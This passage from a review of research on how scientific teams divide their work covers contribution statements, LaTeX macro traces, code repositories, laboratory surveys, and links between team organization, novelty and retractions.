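| All teams | 100 | 12.2 | 100 | 17.8 |

Among teams of the same size, those that divide the work get one citation fewer than those that don't. When all sizes are combined, they get 5.6 more, because they are mostly large teams, and large teams get more citations.

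Haeussler and Sauermann's first result may therefore show only that big projects have both more division of labor and more citations. A well-funded project can hire more people and produce more data, and that alone would make the two correlate.

The second result may not be the true effect, because teams of the same size still differ in how promising their projects are. When Haeussler and Sauermann split each team by its members' citation records, the advantage came from having more of the highly cited members write. Papers had slightly fewer citations when less-cited members made up a larger share of the writers. Accomplished people may write better papers, or they may choose to help write papers that already look good. In the second case, having a lab head help write a weak paper would not increase its citations.

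Holding team size constant can also remove part of the real effect of dividing the work. If a team of 15 can work together only by dividing the work, then part of the benefit is being able to have 15 people, and a comparison between teams of 15 leaves that out. Citations also don't measure other benefits a team may want, such as speed, low cost or trained students.

### Differences between fields

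Larivière and colleagues assigned each of their 87,002 PLOS articles to a field based on the papers it cited and the papers that cited it. Their sample comes from the same publisher as Haeussler and Sauermann's and covers some of the same years, so agreement between the two studies is not fully independent confirmation.

Teams in biomedical research and clinical medicine divided their work most. In these two fields, at most 10% of authors contributed to all five tasks, and 27% to 29% contributed to only one. In mathematics, physics and professional fields, about 25% contributed to all five.

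The most widely shared task also differed by field. In biomedical research, clinical medicine and chemistry, it was data analysis, and most tasks involved about 50% to 60% of authors. In the nine other fields, it was writing. About 70% of authors helped write the paper in biology, engineering, earth and space science, and health, and about 80% did in psychology, the social sciences, mathematics, physics and professional fields. Larivière and colleagues infer that laboratory fields more readily grant authorship for technical work, while in the other fields authors are almost required to help write. If so, part of the difference between fields comes from who is named as an author. A psychologist's research assistant who only ran experimental sessions would not be listed, and the remaining authors would look less specialized.

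The samples outside medicine and biology were small. Biomedical research and clinical medicine made up 88% of the articles, biology 7% and psychology 2%. Every other field made up less than 1%, or fewer than 870 articles over six years. Mathematicians who publish in a mostly biomedical journal also may not be typical of mathematicians in general.

Team size could also account for some of the contrast between fields. Mathematicians tend to work in small teams, and small teams in biology share most of their tasks too. Larivière and colleagues attribute the even sharing of tasks in mathematics to little collaboration and the theoretical nature of the work. They attribute the pattern in physics to a tradition of generous credit. A physicist may be listed under all five tasks because the custom is to treat everyone as a full participant, even if that physicist did only some of them.

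Haeussler and Sauermann compared fields by age instead. They counted a field as new if its main professional society was founded after 1970, as with biotechnology and computational biology. With team size held constant, the share of members who ran experiments was about 5 points lower in new fields, and the share who wrote was about 1 point higher. They suggest that new methods take more effort to learn, so fewer people learn them, which is the fixed-cost argument again. The pattern may also fit Jones's burden of knowledge, if new fields build on old ones and people have to learn both. But the average member's share of tasks was only about 1 point lower in new fields, compared with a 37-point gap between teams of 2 and teams of 14 or more.

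The 2016 working paper found that interdisciplinary teams divided their work less than other teams, while the 2020 article found that they divided it more. The difference probably comes from how the researchers measured interdisciplinarity, since the sample barely changed, from 12,995 papers to 12,964. In 2016 they counted the field labels on each paper. When a paper had four or more labels, team members each performed a share of the tasks about 2 percentage points larger than when it had one, mainly because more people took part in the experiments and the analysis. Haeussler and Sauermann thought that members from different fields might have to work together on the same tasks, each bringing their own techniques.

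A count of field labels can't distinguish a team that combines an engineer and a biologist from a team of bioengineers. In the news summary of the 2020 article, Haeussler emphasizes this difference and says the two kinds of team have "very different" implications for the division of labor. A measure based on the members' own backgrounds could therefore produce a different result, although the summary gives no reason for the change. For now, it would be unwise to use the number of fields a team covers to predict how finely it divides its tasks.

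### Seniority and position

For each task, Larivière and colleagues calculated how long the people who performed it had been publishing.

| Task | Average years since first publication |
|---|---|
| Designing the study | 13.2 |
| Supplying materials or tools | 12.7 |
| Writing | 12.6 |
| Data analysis | 10.5 |
| Running experiments | 6.8 |

Running experiments was the most common contribution among people in roughly their first seven years of publishing and the least common among those with 14 years or more. Data analysis also became less common with seniority, but many experienced researchers still did it. As teams grew, its share declined faster than that of experiments and more slowly than that of writing, which again places it between technical and conceptual work.

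Larivière and colleagues interpret the pattern to mean that people move from technical to conceptual work as they advance. But they compared people of different seniority at about the same time instead of following the same people over time. Many young experimenters leave research, and those who stay may have been more involved in design from the start. Changing roles, selective departure, or both would produce the same averages. Senior researchers' conceptual work also may not reflect skill at it, since a lab head with money and staff can choose the questions regardless of talent.

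Senior authors could also use their position to claim credit for the more prestigious tasks. Haeussler and Sauermann think that responsibility for mistakes discourages false claims, and they note that teams rarely correct their statements. Of roughly 98,000 articles in PLOS ONE by April 2014, only 147 had corrections to contributions or author order. But the low number of corrections is weak evidence that the statements are accurate, because outsiders have no way to notice most errors and a student may not want to challenge a supervisor over one.

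In every field, contributions followed a U-shape across the author list. First authors contributed to more than 82% of the tasks on average, and in a few fields to more than 90%. Last authors contributed to 60% to 68%. Middle authors contributed least, from 42% in biomedical research to 59% in professional fields. A pair has no middle authors, while a team of ten has eight, so adding middle authors with narrow roles can lower a team's average even if the first and last authors do as much as before.

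In laboratory fields, the first author is often a student or postdoctoral researcher, but typically contributed to nearly all the tasks, including design and writing. Teams therefore don't divide simply into senior people who think and junior people who carry out instructions. The narrow technical roles belonged mostly to the middle authors.

### Who works alone

The number of tasks a person performs doesn't show whether they worked with anyone. Lu and colleagues instead sorted authors by whether they shared their tasks. Team-players shared every task with at least one coauthor, and versatiles performed some tasks alone and shared others. Lu and colleagues call those who performed all their tasks alone specialists, but "solo contributors" is clearer here, because the group would include someone who performed four of a paper's five tasks, all alone.

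Team-players made up about 45% of authors in the smallest teams and about 95% in the largest, while solo contributors fell to about 0.5% and versatiles to about 3%. The shares that Lu and colleagues quote for the three groups in the smallest teams add up to 115%, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size. Specialists in Haeussler and Sauermann's sense also became more common in larger teams. The same person can be both a specialist and a team-player. For example, a technician who only runs experiments, alongside six other people who run experiments, has a single task but shares it.

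Contribution statements from large teams rarely credit a task to only one person, so they seldom show a group giving each junior researcher a separate task to finish alone. But broad categories exaggerate how much work was shared, because two people who ran entirely separate experiments are counted as having worked on the same task.

Lu and colleagues then asked whether the three groups reflected a deliberate arrangement. They shuffled who did what in each paper but kept the number of tasks per author and the number of authors per task the same. The shuffled papers had almost the same proportions of solo contributors, versatiles and team-players as the real ones. For example, if only one person supplied materials on a paper, one person still did that task alone after the shuffle. The proportions of the three groups therefore add little information beyond the counts of tasks per author and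 authors per task.

Solo contributors supplied materials or analysis tools much more often than in the shuffled papers, and ran experiments much less often. Among less common tasks, they often supervised the research or revised the article, and some collected samples or managed a database. Versatiles often handled the funding or designed software and models. Some of these tasks can be finished by one person and handed over, like collecting a set of samples. But a supervisor has to deal with everyone else's work, so being the only person listed for supervision reflects authority rather than working separately from the team.

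### Whether a longer list of tasks changes the picture

All these results come from the old list of five PLOS categories. Later research, including Bianchini and Coroama's work on changes since 2022, uses the CRediT list of 14 roles. In 2021 Larivière and colleagues applied the longer list to 30,054 papers published in PLOS journals in 2017 and 2018. The main pattern by author position held, and middle authors still contributed least. A smaller proportion of authors wrote the original draft than "wrote the paper" under the old list.

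Li, Zhang and Larivière (2023) compared the two lists directly in *Are research contributions assigned differently under the two contributorship classification systems*. They used 198,465 PLOS ONE articles from 2012 to 2020, 122,170 with the old list and 76,295 with CRediT. They matched each old category to one or more CRediT entries, then compared the share of authors who performed each task in teams of the same size. The average number of authors barely changed when the journal switched to CRediT in 2016, so different team sizes are unlikely to explain what they found.

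For design, experiments and analysis, the share of authors fell with team size in much the same way under both lists, though the shares were slightly lower under CRediT. Li and colleagues suggest this is because people need to do more to be listed under a narrower category. For design, the way they matched the categories may also explain the lower share. The old category covered both having the idea and designing the study, but they compared it only with CRediT's conceptualization entry. They left out methodology, the entry for designing the methods, even though authors claimed it slightly more often than conceptualization. An author who designed the procedure but did not have the idea would therefore be missing from the CRediT share.

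Supplying materials had no good equivalent in the new list. First authors often claimed data curation and last authors often claimed funding acquisition, while people who supplied materials under the old list were spread more widely across author positions. A study that combines these entries to extend the old category past 2016 would report a change in who supplies materials, even though only the form had changed.

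Writing changed most. CRediT separates writing the original draft from review and editing, and Li and colleagues found that many more authors claimed review and editing, especially middle authors in large teams. Among the authors whose gender they could infer, 315,601 had credit for review and editing, 220,589 for performing experiments or collecting evidence, and 162,469 for the original draft. Writing is therefore the task that most authors share only if it includes review and editing.

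The reversal between writers and experimenters depends on what counts as writing. The drop from 90% to 32% was measured with a category that didn't specify how much writing was enough. Writing may remain common even in a team of 20 if commenting on a draft counts, but if only the original draft counts, even fewer people write than the old figures suggest. The contrast between design and experiments depends less on definitions, because both categories gave similar results under the two lists. It is therefore safer evidence that larger teams concentrate conceptual work.

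Li and colleagues suspect that some people are credited with review and editing to meet authorship rules that require everyone to help with the text. A middle author who ran two assays needs a writing task to qualify, and review and editing is the easiest to claim. If this is common, many of these credits are a courtesy and do not reflect how the team decided to divide the work.

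## Traces in manuscripts and code as a check on self-reports

Teams write their own contribution statements, so a reader usually can't tell a courtesy credit from a real one. In *Hidden Division of Labor in Scientific Teams*, Pei, Yang and Wu (2025) point out that the corresponding or senior author often decides who gets credit for what. Junior researchers care more than senior ones about how teams discuss and write the statements, according to Georgia Tech's *Contribution statements and author order on research studies still leave readers guessing*, a news release about a survey of more than 6,000 corresponding authors. Most statements also leave out how much each author contributed, and only one of the ten prominent journals in the same research required that information.

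### Asking the same authors twice

In 2001 and 2002, a general medical journal in Croatia tested whether authors would describe their work the same way twice. For each of 201 articles, the corresponding author filled in a checklist of 11 contributions for every author. Four to six weeks later, each author filled in the same checklist about their own work. About 70% of the corresponding authors changed at least one answer about themselves.

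That figure can be high even when individual answers are fairly stable. If each of the 11 answers had an independent 10% chance of changing, 69% of people would change at least one. Some answers were much more stable than others. Only 4% of corresponding authors changed their answer about designing the study, but 20% changed it about drafting the article and 23% about supplying materials or patients. The finding that large teams concentrate study design therefore rests on more stable answers than the finding about writing. Coauthors also ticked more boxes for themselves than the corresponding author had ticked for them.

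In 2005 the same journal randomly gave authors on 181 manuscripts either tick boxes or a scale from 0 (none) to 4 (full) to report their contributions. For almost every type of contribution, the share of authors who ticked the box was similar to the share who rated their part as at least moderate. So a 1 in an author-task matrix may usually mean at least a moderate contribution, and a 0 can mean a small contribution rather than none.

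### Private estimates of effort

Applicants for two Canadian awards, one for doctoral students and one for postdoctoral researchers, must submit confidential estimates of the percentage of the work they did on each of their papers. Donner and Vincent-Lamarre (2025), in *Almost Always Unequal*, analyzed 46,910 of these estimates from 2016 to 2021. On two-author papers, first authors claimed 79% of the work on average and second authors claimed 49%, for a total of 128%. On three-author papers, the averages were 77%, 41% and 37%, for a total of 155%.

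Donner and Vincent-Lamarre scaled the three-author figures down to 50%, 26% and 24%. This assumes that people in every position exaggerate by the same proportion. Donner and Vincent-Lamarre could not check that assumption because they had only one author's estimate for each paper. The applicants were also competing for money. Even so, the gap between first authors and the rest is large.

On papers with four or more authors, last authors claimed more than the authors just before them. Contribution statements show a similar rise at the end of the author list. But the last authors in this sample were early-career applicants, few of whom would have been lab heads, so the two patterns may have different causes.

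Researchers also have doubts about coauthors' contributions that they express in private but don't publish. *Honorary authorship is highly prevalent in health sciences* combines six surveys with 2,758 respondents. On average, 26% thought that at least one coauthor of a particular paper had not done enough to deserve authorship.

### Macros as writing signatures

People also leave traces of their work without meaning to claim credit. Yang, Pei and Wu (2025), in *Writing Patterns Reveal a Hidden Division of Labor in Scientific Teams*, looked for such traces in LaTeX files. LaTeX is a typesetting system standard in fields with many equations. Its users type commands along with their text and can define macros, which are short commands that stand for longer ones. For example, a scientist named Huber used `\ssm` as shorthand for a style of subscript.

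Researchers tend to copy their macros from one paper to the next, and the variety is enormous. The dataset in *Competition and Selection Among Conventions* (2017) has about 2.6 million different macro definitions from 222,689 authors. A familiar macro can therefore hint at who typed a passage. Yang and colleagues turned this into a measure of writing in four steps:

1. They listed every macro in each author's earlier papers, including those with coauthors.
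2. When a macro from an author's list appeared in a new paper, they credited it to that author. If it was on several coauthors' lists, those coauthors shared the credit.
3. They divided each author's credited macros by the total for the paper, which gave the author's share of the writing.
4. They counted each author's macros by section, then divided by that author's total to show where the author had concentrated.

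A 2012 paper by Huber and Lindner has 40 macros credited to Lindner and 8 to Huber, which gives Lindner 83% of the credited macros. But Lindner's list had 195 macros and Huber's had only 26, so Lindner also had 88% of the entries on the two lists. The split could reflect the length of the lists as much as who wrote the paper.

Macros also spread between collaborators. After the 2012 paper, Lindner began using Huber's `\ssm`. *Tracing the Use of Practices through Networks of Collaboration* (2017), which inspired the method, used macros because collaborators pass them on. It kept only definitions longer than 20 characters, which people are unlikely to invent independently. A macro can therefore identify a group of collaborators better than it identifies any one member, and frequent coauthors become hard to tell apart.

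### Who writes which sections

Yang and colleagues applied the method to 411,808 papers in which they could credit at least one author with part of a major section. First authors concentrated on technical sections, such as methods, experiments and results, while last authors concentrated more on conceptual ones, such as the introduction and discussion. In a subset of 61,931 papers, people who worked on one conceptual section also tended to work on the others, and the same was true of technical sections.

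These results describe where each author concentrated, not who wrote most of a section. Suppose a paper's first author has 60 macros, six of them in the introduction, and its last author has ten, three of them in the introduction. The last author concentrated more on the introduction, with 30% of their macros there compared with 10% of the first author's, but the first author has twice as many macros in it. This pattern may be common, since first authors had the most macros overall.

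The evidence on introductions is also weaker than one would expect from the number of papers. The method mainly detects work on equations, and Pei and colleagues assume that people who write the equations also help write the text. A lab head who rewrites an introduction in plain prose may leave no macros. With more than 400,000 papers, even a tiny difference between authors will be statistically significant.

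### How well the macro method works

Yang and colleagues compared their results with 1,276 contribution statements from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and *PLOS ONE*. Of the people they identified as writers, 88% were also writers according to the statements (precision). They found 69% of the writers in the statements (recall).

The precision is less impressive if most authors help write their papers anyway. In Haeussler and Sauermann's two-person teams, 90% of members helped write the paper, so guessing that everyone wrote would give a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 1. Yang and colleagues don't report how well that guess would do on their papers. The statements also don't show which sections each author wrote, so this comparison can't confirm the main finding.

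Yang and colleagues made a more direct check using Overleaf, an online LaTeX editor that records every change. They counted the edits to two papers by hand, which gave them 14 records, each for one author on one paper. The correlation between edits and macros was 0.50 (p = 0.07). With so few records, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 0.8.

In the earlier version of the study, Pei and colleagues report a stronger result for the same number of records. The versions also differ in other ways.

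| | Pei and colleagues (earlier) | Yang and colleagues (later) |
|---|---|---|
| Statements compared | 469 | 1,276 |
| Precision | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Recall | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Precision for *Nature* alone | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| Correlation with Overleaf edits | 0.6 (Spearman), p < 0.05 | 0.50 (Pearson), p = 0.07 |
| Dates of the 411,808 papers | 1994–2020 | 1991–2023 |

Precision and recall barely changed when the number of statements nearly tripled, which is reassuring. The Overleaf result is significant at the usual 5% level with one type of correlation but not with the other, so it is weak evidence. One of the date ranges is probably a mistake, because the number of papers is identical.

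The method is also biased against junior authors. A student writing a first paper has no earlier macros and gets no credit, while a professor with a hundred papers has a long list that will match many macros by chance. First authors had the most macros even though they are often junior, which makes that result more convincing. The finding that last authors in large teams had more macros than middle authors is less convincing, because it may simply reflect their longer careers.

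### Who writes the code

Code repositories record individual changes, so researchers don't have to guess who contributed what from writing style. *Code Contribution and Credit in Science* (Brown, Slaughter and Weber, 2025) linked 138,596 articles to their repositories on GitHub, which stores code and records which account made each change. About 94% of the articles came from Papers with Code, a site that links machine learning papers to their code.

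To match accounts to authors, two people labeled 2,999 pairs of names and accounts. Brown and colleagues then trained a language model to recognize, for instance, that "jdoe" might be Jane Doe. On people and accounts not in its training data, the model had a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.95. On articles from other sources, these fell to 0.92 and 0.87.

The team analysis was limited to 19,900 articles with 3 to 11 authors, at least one citation, and no code changes more than 90 days after publication. The table shows the percentage of authors in each position who changed anything in the repository, calculated from the study's counts.

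| Field | First authors | Middle authors | Last authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health sciences | 67% | 6% | 9% |
| Life sciences | 66% | 8% | 13% |
| Physical sciences, including computing | 70% | 10% | 7% |
| Social sciences | 70% | 13% | 11% |
| All fields | 70% | 10% | 8% |

The average paper had 4.8 authors, and only one of them contributed code. The number of coders stayed about the same in larger teams, whereas many more people run experiments as a team grows. This difference fits the idea that a team saves effort by having one person learn a task, although it may also be hard for several people to work on a small program at once.

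Repositories can also omit people who wrote code, since if three people write it and one uploads it, only the uploader appears in the record. At least a tenth of the repositories for research articles had no more than a day of activity, which suggests that someone copied in finished code. The true number of coders per paper is probably somewhat higher than one.

### Coders outside the author list

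Brown and colleagues found that 28.6% of the papers had at least one code contributor whom they could not match to an author. They describe these people as contributors without authorship credit, but when they looked up 200 of them, they concluded that 39% were not authors and 30.5% were authors the model had missed. They could not classify the other 30.5%. If the same proportions held for papers, roughly 11% to 20% would have a coder missing from the author list.

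Half of the confirmed non-authors made less than 3% of the changes to the repository, and some edited only the documentation. A quarter made more than about 11%, which could be a real contribution to the research. Contribution statements would normally leave out all of these non-authors.

Brown and colleagues also examined how coding relates to credit. Each additional author who coded was associated with about 4% more citations for the paper, but this association was no longer statistically significant after they adjusted for field or open access. They measured credit for individuals with the h-index, the largest number *h* for which a researcher has *h* papers with at least *h* citations each. After adjustment for number of publications, researchers who contributed code to all their papers in the dataset had an h-index about 62% lower than those who never did.

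Seniority could explain much of this gap, so it doesn't show that writing code lowers a researcher's h-index. Young researchers write more code and have had less time to collect citations, and Brown and colleagues did not adjust for career length. Among researchers who were most often first authors, those who always coded had an h-index only about a fifth lower than those who never did, and those who coded occasionally had one about 15% higher.

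### Where traces and statements agree

The agreement is strongest on the first author's central role in technical work. First authors report contributing to nearly every task, have the most macros, and write most of the code. These records have different enough weaknesses that a shared error is unlikely. For example, a student might exaggerate their contribution on a form, but the macro method would tend to undercount it.

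Statements and macros also both indicate that last authors lean toward conceptual work. This is less certain, because macros capture so little ordinary prose. Editing histories from many more papers would be needed to show how much of an introduction the lab head writes.

Records of code and contribution statements differ most on how many people share the work. In the older PLOS statements, about half of authors had analyzed the data, but only about a fifth of authors in the GitHub sample had contributed code. Both figures can be accurate, since a person can help interpret a graph without writing the program that drew it. The lower figure is the better guide for a group deciding how many programmers it needs.

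Two-thirds of the authors who contributed code were first authors, who usually also help design the study and write the paper. This is surprising because middle authors hold most of the narrow technical roles in contribution statements, and a program is easier to test on its own than an interpretation is. A team might therefore be expected to give the programming to middle authors.

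## What surveys and observation inside laboratories show about output

Contribution statements and code repositories describe one finished paper at a time, so researchers have to compare whole laboratories over several years to learn whether a way of dividing work goes with higher output. *Adaptating Organization in Science* (Shibayama, Baba and Walsh, 2013) makes this comparison for university biology laboratories in Japan.

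They interviewed 30 researchers and in 2010 sent a questionnaire to 900 full professors who headed laboratories at 56 universities. Of these, 396 (44%) responded. All had recently held national grants, so the sample leaves out less active laboratories. The main analysis covers the 309 laboratories with at least one PhD student and one junior researcher, such as an assistant professor or postdoc. These laboratories averaged about nine people.

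The questionnaire split research into six tasks across three phases: planning (choosing the subject, forming the hypothesis and planning the experiment), execution (running experiments and analyzing data) and writing. For each task, lab heads rated their own role and that of associate professors, junior researchers and PhD students as none (0), supporting (1) or leading (2). Several ranks could lead the same task. The ratings therefore show how far work was divided between the lab head and the other members, but not how the other members divided it among themselves.

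Lab heads also placed their research on a five-point scale from mostly basic (aimed at advancing theory and knowledge) to mostly applied (aimed at solving practical problems). Shibayama and colleagues classed the 55% who answered "mostly basic" as basic and everyone else as applied. The applied group therefore includes laboratories that do more basic than applied work, but it still filed more patent applications than the basic group, 0.85 a year compared with 0.31.

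| Arrangement | All laboratories | Basic | Applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members have a leading role in planning | 32% | 34% | 30% |
| Lab head has a leading role in execution | 49% | 48% | 49% |
| Members have a leading role in writing | 53% | 50% | 57% |

According to their heads, only 35% of laboratories had a strict split, in which members did not lead planning and the head did not lead execution. Students might have described the laboratories differently.

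### Output in basic and applied laboratories

Shibayama and colleagues measured each laboratory's output by counting the papers from 2007 to 2011 on which its head was an author, because biology lab heads are usually authors on everything their laboratory publishes. They also counted citations, adjusted for each paper's age. They divided both totals by the number of lab heads and junior researchers, and adjusted for factors including the head's earlier citations, research budget, university rank and subfield.

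The table converts their estimates into percentages. Each row shows the difference in output associated with a one-point higher score on the 0–2 scale, and an asterisk marks results significant at the 5% level.

| One point more of | Citations, basic | Citations, applied | Papers, basic | Papers, applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members' role in planning | +52%* | +43% | +32%* | −3% |
| Lab head's role in execution | +59%* | −32%* | +23%* | −24%* |
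| Lab head writing in place of members | +59% | +16% | +31% | −10% |

The clearest contrast is in execution, where basic laboratories had more citations when the head took a greater part in experiments and analysis, and applied laboratories had fewer. Both estimates are imprecise. For heads who scored one point higher on participation, the 95% confidence intervals run from 16% to 118% more citations in basic laboratories and from 11% to 48% fewer in applied ones. One point is a large difference, since the standard deviation across laboratories was 0.57.

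Shibayama, Baba and Walsh (2015) conclude in the published version, *Organizational design of University laboratories*, that sharing tasks across ranks is more productive in basic research and rigid separation in applied research. The 2013 estimates support this for execution but not for every phase. In applied laboratories, members' involvement in planning was associated with more citations, though the evidence is weak (p < 0.10). In basic laboratories, output tended to be higher when the head took over the writing, which means more separation between ranks. A basic laboratory that followed the estimates would share planning and execution but leave most of the writing to its head.

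That would be awkward for a laboratory that trains future lab heads, because students also need to learn to write papers. Shibayama and colleagues recognize this conflict and think it is worst for younger lab heads, who face more pressure to publish.

Another weakness is that the execution score combines running experiments with analyzing data, so a professor who leads the analysis but never touches an experiment can score the same as one who helps with both. The result may therefore reflect data analysis as much as bench work.

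### Unpredictability as an explanation

Shibayama and colleagues explain the contrast mainly by how predictable the research is. In basic research, an unexpected result can change the question, so whoever revises the plan needs to see results quickly. A lab head who works near the students can catch a fatal mistake before they lose weeks to it, or recognize that an odd reading is a discovery. Applied projects have clearer goals and more stable plans, so the lab head's time is better spent elsewhere.

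The execution results fit this explanation well. The difference between basic and applied laboratories was significant for both citations and papers (p < 0.001). The negative association was also more evident among older applied laboratories, as one would expect if senior professors give up more valuable work to run experiments.

Members' involvement in planning was associated with 52% more citations in basic laboratories and 43% more in applied ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The difference was larger for papers, but still not significant at the 5% level. These findings fit less well with the idea that members are especially useful planners in basic research because they are the first to see results that change the plan.

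Whether a laboratory does basic research is also only a rough indicator of how unpredictable its work is. The questionnaire asked lab heads whether their research was exploratory or confirmatory, and their answers correlated at just 0.23 with whether the laboratory was basic. Grouping the laboratories by those answers would test the explanation more directly.

Bench work may also keep lab heads competent to judge results. One interviewee said that heads who only manage often misread experiments and "make silly instructions to their members", who then follow them. But techniques change in applied biology too, so this benefit could explain the contrast only if current technical knowledge were much less useful in applied laboratories, or if maintaining it interfered much more with heads' other work.

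### Motivation or experience

Shibayama and colleagues suggest that members work harder on a project they helped choose. One lab head told them that members need strong motivation of their own to get through the laborious work of carrying out a project, and that involving them in planning provides it.

If extra effort were the main reason, members' planning should be associated with more papers as well as more citations. This was true in basic laboratories, but applied laboratories produced about the same number of papers regardless of members' planning.

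The link between output and letting PhD students lead in planning seems to depend on the type of research. In about 20% of laboratories, junior researchers but not PhD students lead in planning. In another 20% both lead, and in 60% neither does. Laboratories where only junior researchers led had higher output than those where neither did. In basic research, letting PhD students lead as well brought no further gain and may have reduced output. One lab head described a student who pursued an unpromising idea until later literature proved it wrong. In applied research, the gain was larger when both led than when only junior researchers did, perhaps because people learn to plan applied projects sooner than basic ones.

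The benefit of members' planning was significant at Japan's seven most prestigious national universities but not at the others. This difference and the results for students suggest that experience and ability matter more than motivation, which the survey did not measure. Junior researchers may need some experience before a larger role in planning improves a laboratory's output, particularly when the problem is open-ended.

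Lab heads who involved members in planning were also more likely to say that they monitored PhD students frequently and gave them scientifically important projects. Frequent monitoring could prevent wasted work, and important projects would attract citations no matter who planned them.

### Laboratories choose their own organization

All these results compare different laboratories at about the same time, and no one assigned the laboratories' organization at random. A professor with brilliant postdocs may let them plan, for example, but that laboratory would publish well under almost any arrangement. Shibayama and colleagues adjusted for university rank as a proxy for members' ability, but they acknowledge that ability is hard to measure and could affect both the division of tasks and output.

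Causation could also run the other way. An applied laboratory that is falling behind may need its head to help with experiments, which would make heads' bench work look harmful. The interviews provide some evidence against this, because researchers said that many heads do experiments because they enjoy them, even when they have enough staff.

Selection could explain the planning result more easily than the contrast in execution. To produce that contrast, it would have to work differently in each type of laboratory, making bench work look helpful in basic ones and harmful in applied ones. This is possible, since professors in medical schools and science departments may have different reasons for returning to the bench.

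Even if some laboratories produce more because their heads work at the bench, laboratories that organize themselves differently may not benefit from doing the same. Suppose half of lab heads are gifted experimenters who produce 12 papers when they work at the bench and 9 when they only manage. The other half produce 8 at the bench and 10 as managers. If all the heads choose the role in which they produce more, a survey will show 12 papers from those at the bench and 10 from those who manage. But moving the managers to the bench would reduce their output from 10 to 8.

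Among the Japanese laboratories, heads led in execution in 48% of basic laboratories and 49% of applied ones, even though the estimates imply that this raises output in basic laboratories and lowers it in applied ones. Either many heads could increase output by changing what they do, or the estimates don't measure what would happen if they changed. A one-time survey can't distinguish these possibilities. Following the same laboratories before and after their heads stop working at the bench would help, especially if the heads stop for a reason unrelated to the research, such as becoming department chair.

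### How projects change as they grow

*The bureaucratization of science* (Walsh and Lee, 2015) uses a large survey of research projects to test whether scientific groups, like other organizations, become more bureaucratic as they grow. Here "bureaucratic" means formally organized and doesn't imply red tape. *Rethinking Science as a Vocation*, a later presentation by Lee and Walsh, lists division of labor, standardized procedures, hierarchy and decentralized decisions as the features associated with group size.

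A laboratory can become more hierarchical and more decentralized at the same time. A professor with three students can make every decision, but one with 25 people may appoint group leaders and let them decide which experiments to run each week.

The increases became smaller as projects grew, so going from 5 people to 10 would change a project's organization more than going from 25 to 30. Specialization in contribution statements similarly levels off once teams reach about 15 people, although the evidence here comes from scientists' descriptions of their projects. For some features, the effect of size also depended on how interdependent the work is in a field, so no single team size marks the point at which a project needs formal rules.

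The link between team size and a strict division of labor can be weak. In *Creativity in scientific teams*, Lee, Walsh and Wang (2014) surveyed US scientists about the project behind one of their papers. Respondents rated from 1 to 5 how far the project had "a strict division of labor with each person responsible for a specific part". This rating had a correlation of 0.14 with team size (on a logarithmic scale), compared with 0.30 for a question about outsourcing work to other research groups.

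Contribution statements show a much clearer effect of team size, but they measure something different. In a team of 20 with ten experimenters, many people have narrow roles, but members may not feel that each person is responsible for a specific part. Larger projects seem more likely to send a separate piece of work to another group than to give every member their own piece.

### Novelty and impact

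Lee and colleagues also asked whether teams that divide their work produce more original papers. They analyzed 1,493 multi-author papers from 2001 to 2006 by researchers at universities and hospitals. They sampled extra papers from the 1% most cited in each field and year, then weighted the results to correct for this.

They measured novelty by how unusual a paper's combinations of references were. For each pair of journals $i$ and $j$ in a reference list, they calculated

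$$C_{ij} = \frac{N_{ij}\,N}{N_i\,N_j}$$

where $N_{ij}$ is the number of times that papers published that year cited the two journals together, $N_i$ and $N_j$ are the numbers of pairs that include each journal, and $N$ is the number of all pairs. If each journal appears in 10,000 of a million pairs, chance would put them together about 100 times. If they appear together only 20 times, $C_{ij}$ is 0.2, so the combination is rare. Lee and colleagues took the value at the 10th percentile of each paper's pairs, which represents its more unusual combinations. They then took the logarithm and reversed its sign so that higher scores meant more novelty.

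Novelty rose with the strictness of the division of labor up to about the middle of the scale, then leveled off and declined slightly. The table gives the difference from a team that answered 1, predicted from the estimates.

| Strictness of division | Predicted difference in novelty, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 1 (not at all) | 0 |
| 2 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 0.34 |
| 4 | 0.33 |
| 5 (very much) | 0.21 |

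These differences are modest, and they don't account for team size. Once Lee and colleagues adjusted for size and the mix of fields, the association between novelty and their combined measure of strict division and outsourcing was weak (p < 0.10). The mix of fields was more clearly associated with novelty, with a team split evenly between two fields scoring about 0.28 standard deviations higher than a team from one field.

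Novelty also peaked at about seven authors. The advantage of larger teams almost disappeared after adjustment for fields and division of labor, so it seems to come from including different kinds of people rather than from numbers alone. Part of this effect may result from how novelty is measured, however, because a chemist and a psychologist are likely to cite different journals even if their joint idea is ordinary.

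Lee and colleagues measured impact by whether a paper was among the 1% most cited in its field and year. They conclude that neither the mix of fields nor the division of labor directly affected impact once they accounted for novelty. But in their model that also includes team size, the combined score for strict division and outsourcing has a significant negative coefficient (−0.04, p < 0.05). For a paper with a 1% chance of reaching the top group, a score four points higher on the 2–10 scale would reduce that chance to roughly 0.65%. Haeussler and Sauermann also found that more divided teams were cited slightly less than other teams of the same size.

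Larger teams were much more likely to reach the top group. In the same model, doubling the number of authors would raise a 1% chance to nearly 3%. Lee and colleagues attribute this largely to networks, since more authors give more talks, know more colleagues and write more later papers that can cite their own work. If so, part of large teams' citation advantage has little to do with how they divide the research.

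Scientists also choose their collaborators to suit the idea, so a varied team may be the result of a novel project rather than its cause. Lee and colleagues tried to limit this problem by excluding projects that had gone largely as planned. The general pattern remained, but the declines in novelty at high levels of division and size were no longer statistically significant. It is therefore safer to conclude that stricter division eventually stops increasing novelty than that very strict division reduces it.

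### Errors that no one else can see

A laboratory can increase its output while also publishing more mistakes. *Pathogenic organization in science* (Walsh, Lee and Tang, 2019) compared 195 retracted papers with 349 similar ones that had not been retracted. With team size held constant, teams that divided their work more had a higher rate of retraction. An earlier version of the paper (2018) compared 262 retracted papers with 494 others and found an effect in the same direction.

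Lee and Walsh's measure was the share of tasks that exactly one person performed, as they explain in a post on the LSE Impact Blog. Of the two invented teams described earlier, team A's share is 50%, because only one person did task 1 and only one person did task 3. Team B's share is zero, because at least two people did each task.

This differs from the division between ranks in the Japanese survey. If a professor never enters the laboratory but six students all run the same assay, the ranks are strictly separated, yet no one works on the experiments alone. Such a laboratory could have the strict separation associated with higher output in applied research without the single-person tasks associated with retractions.

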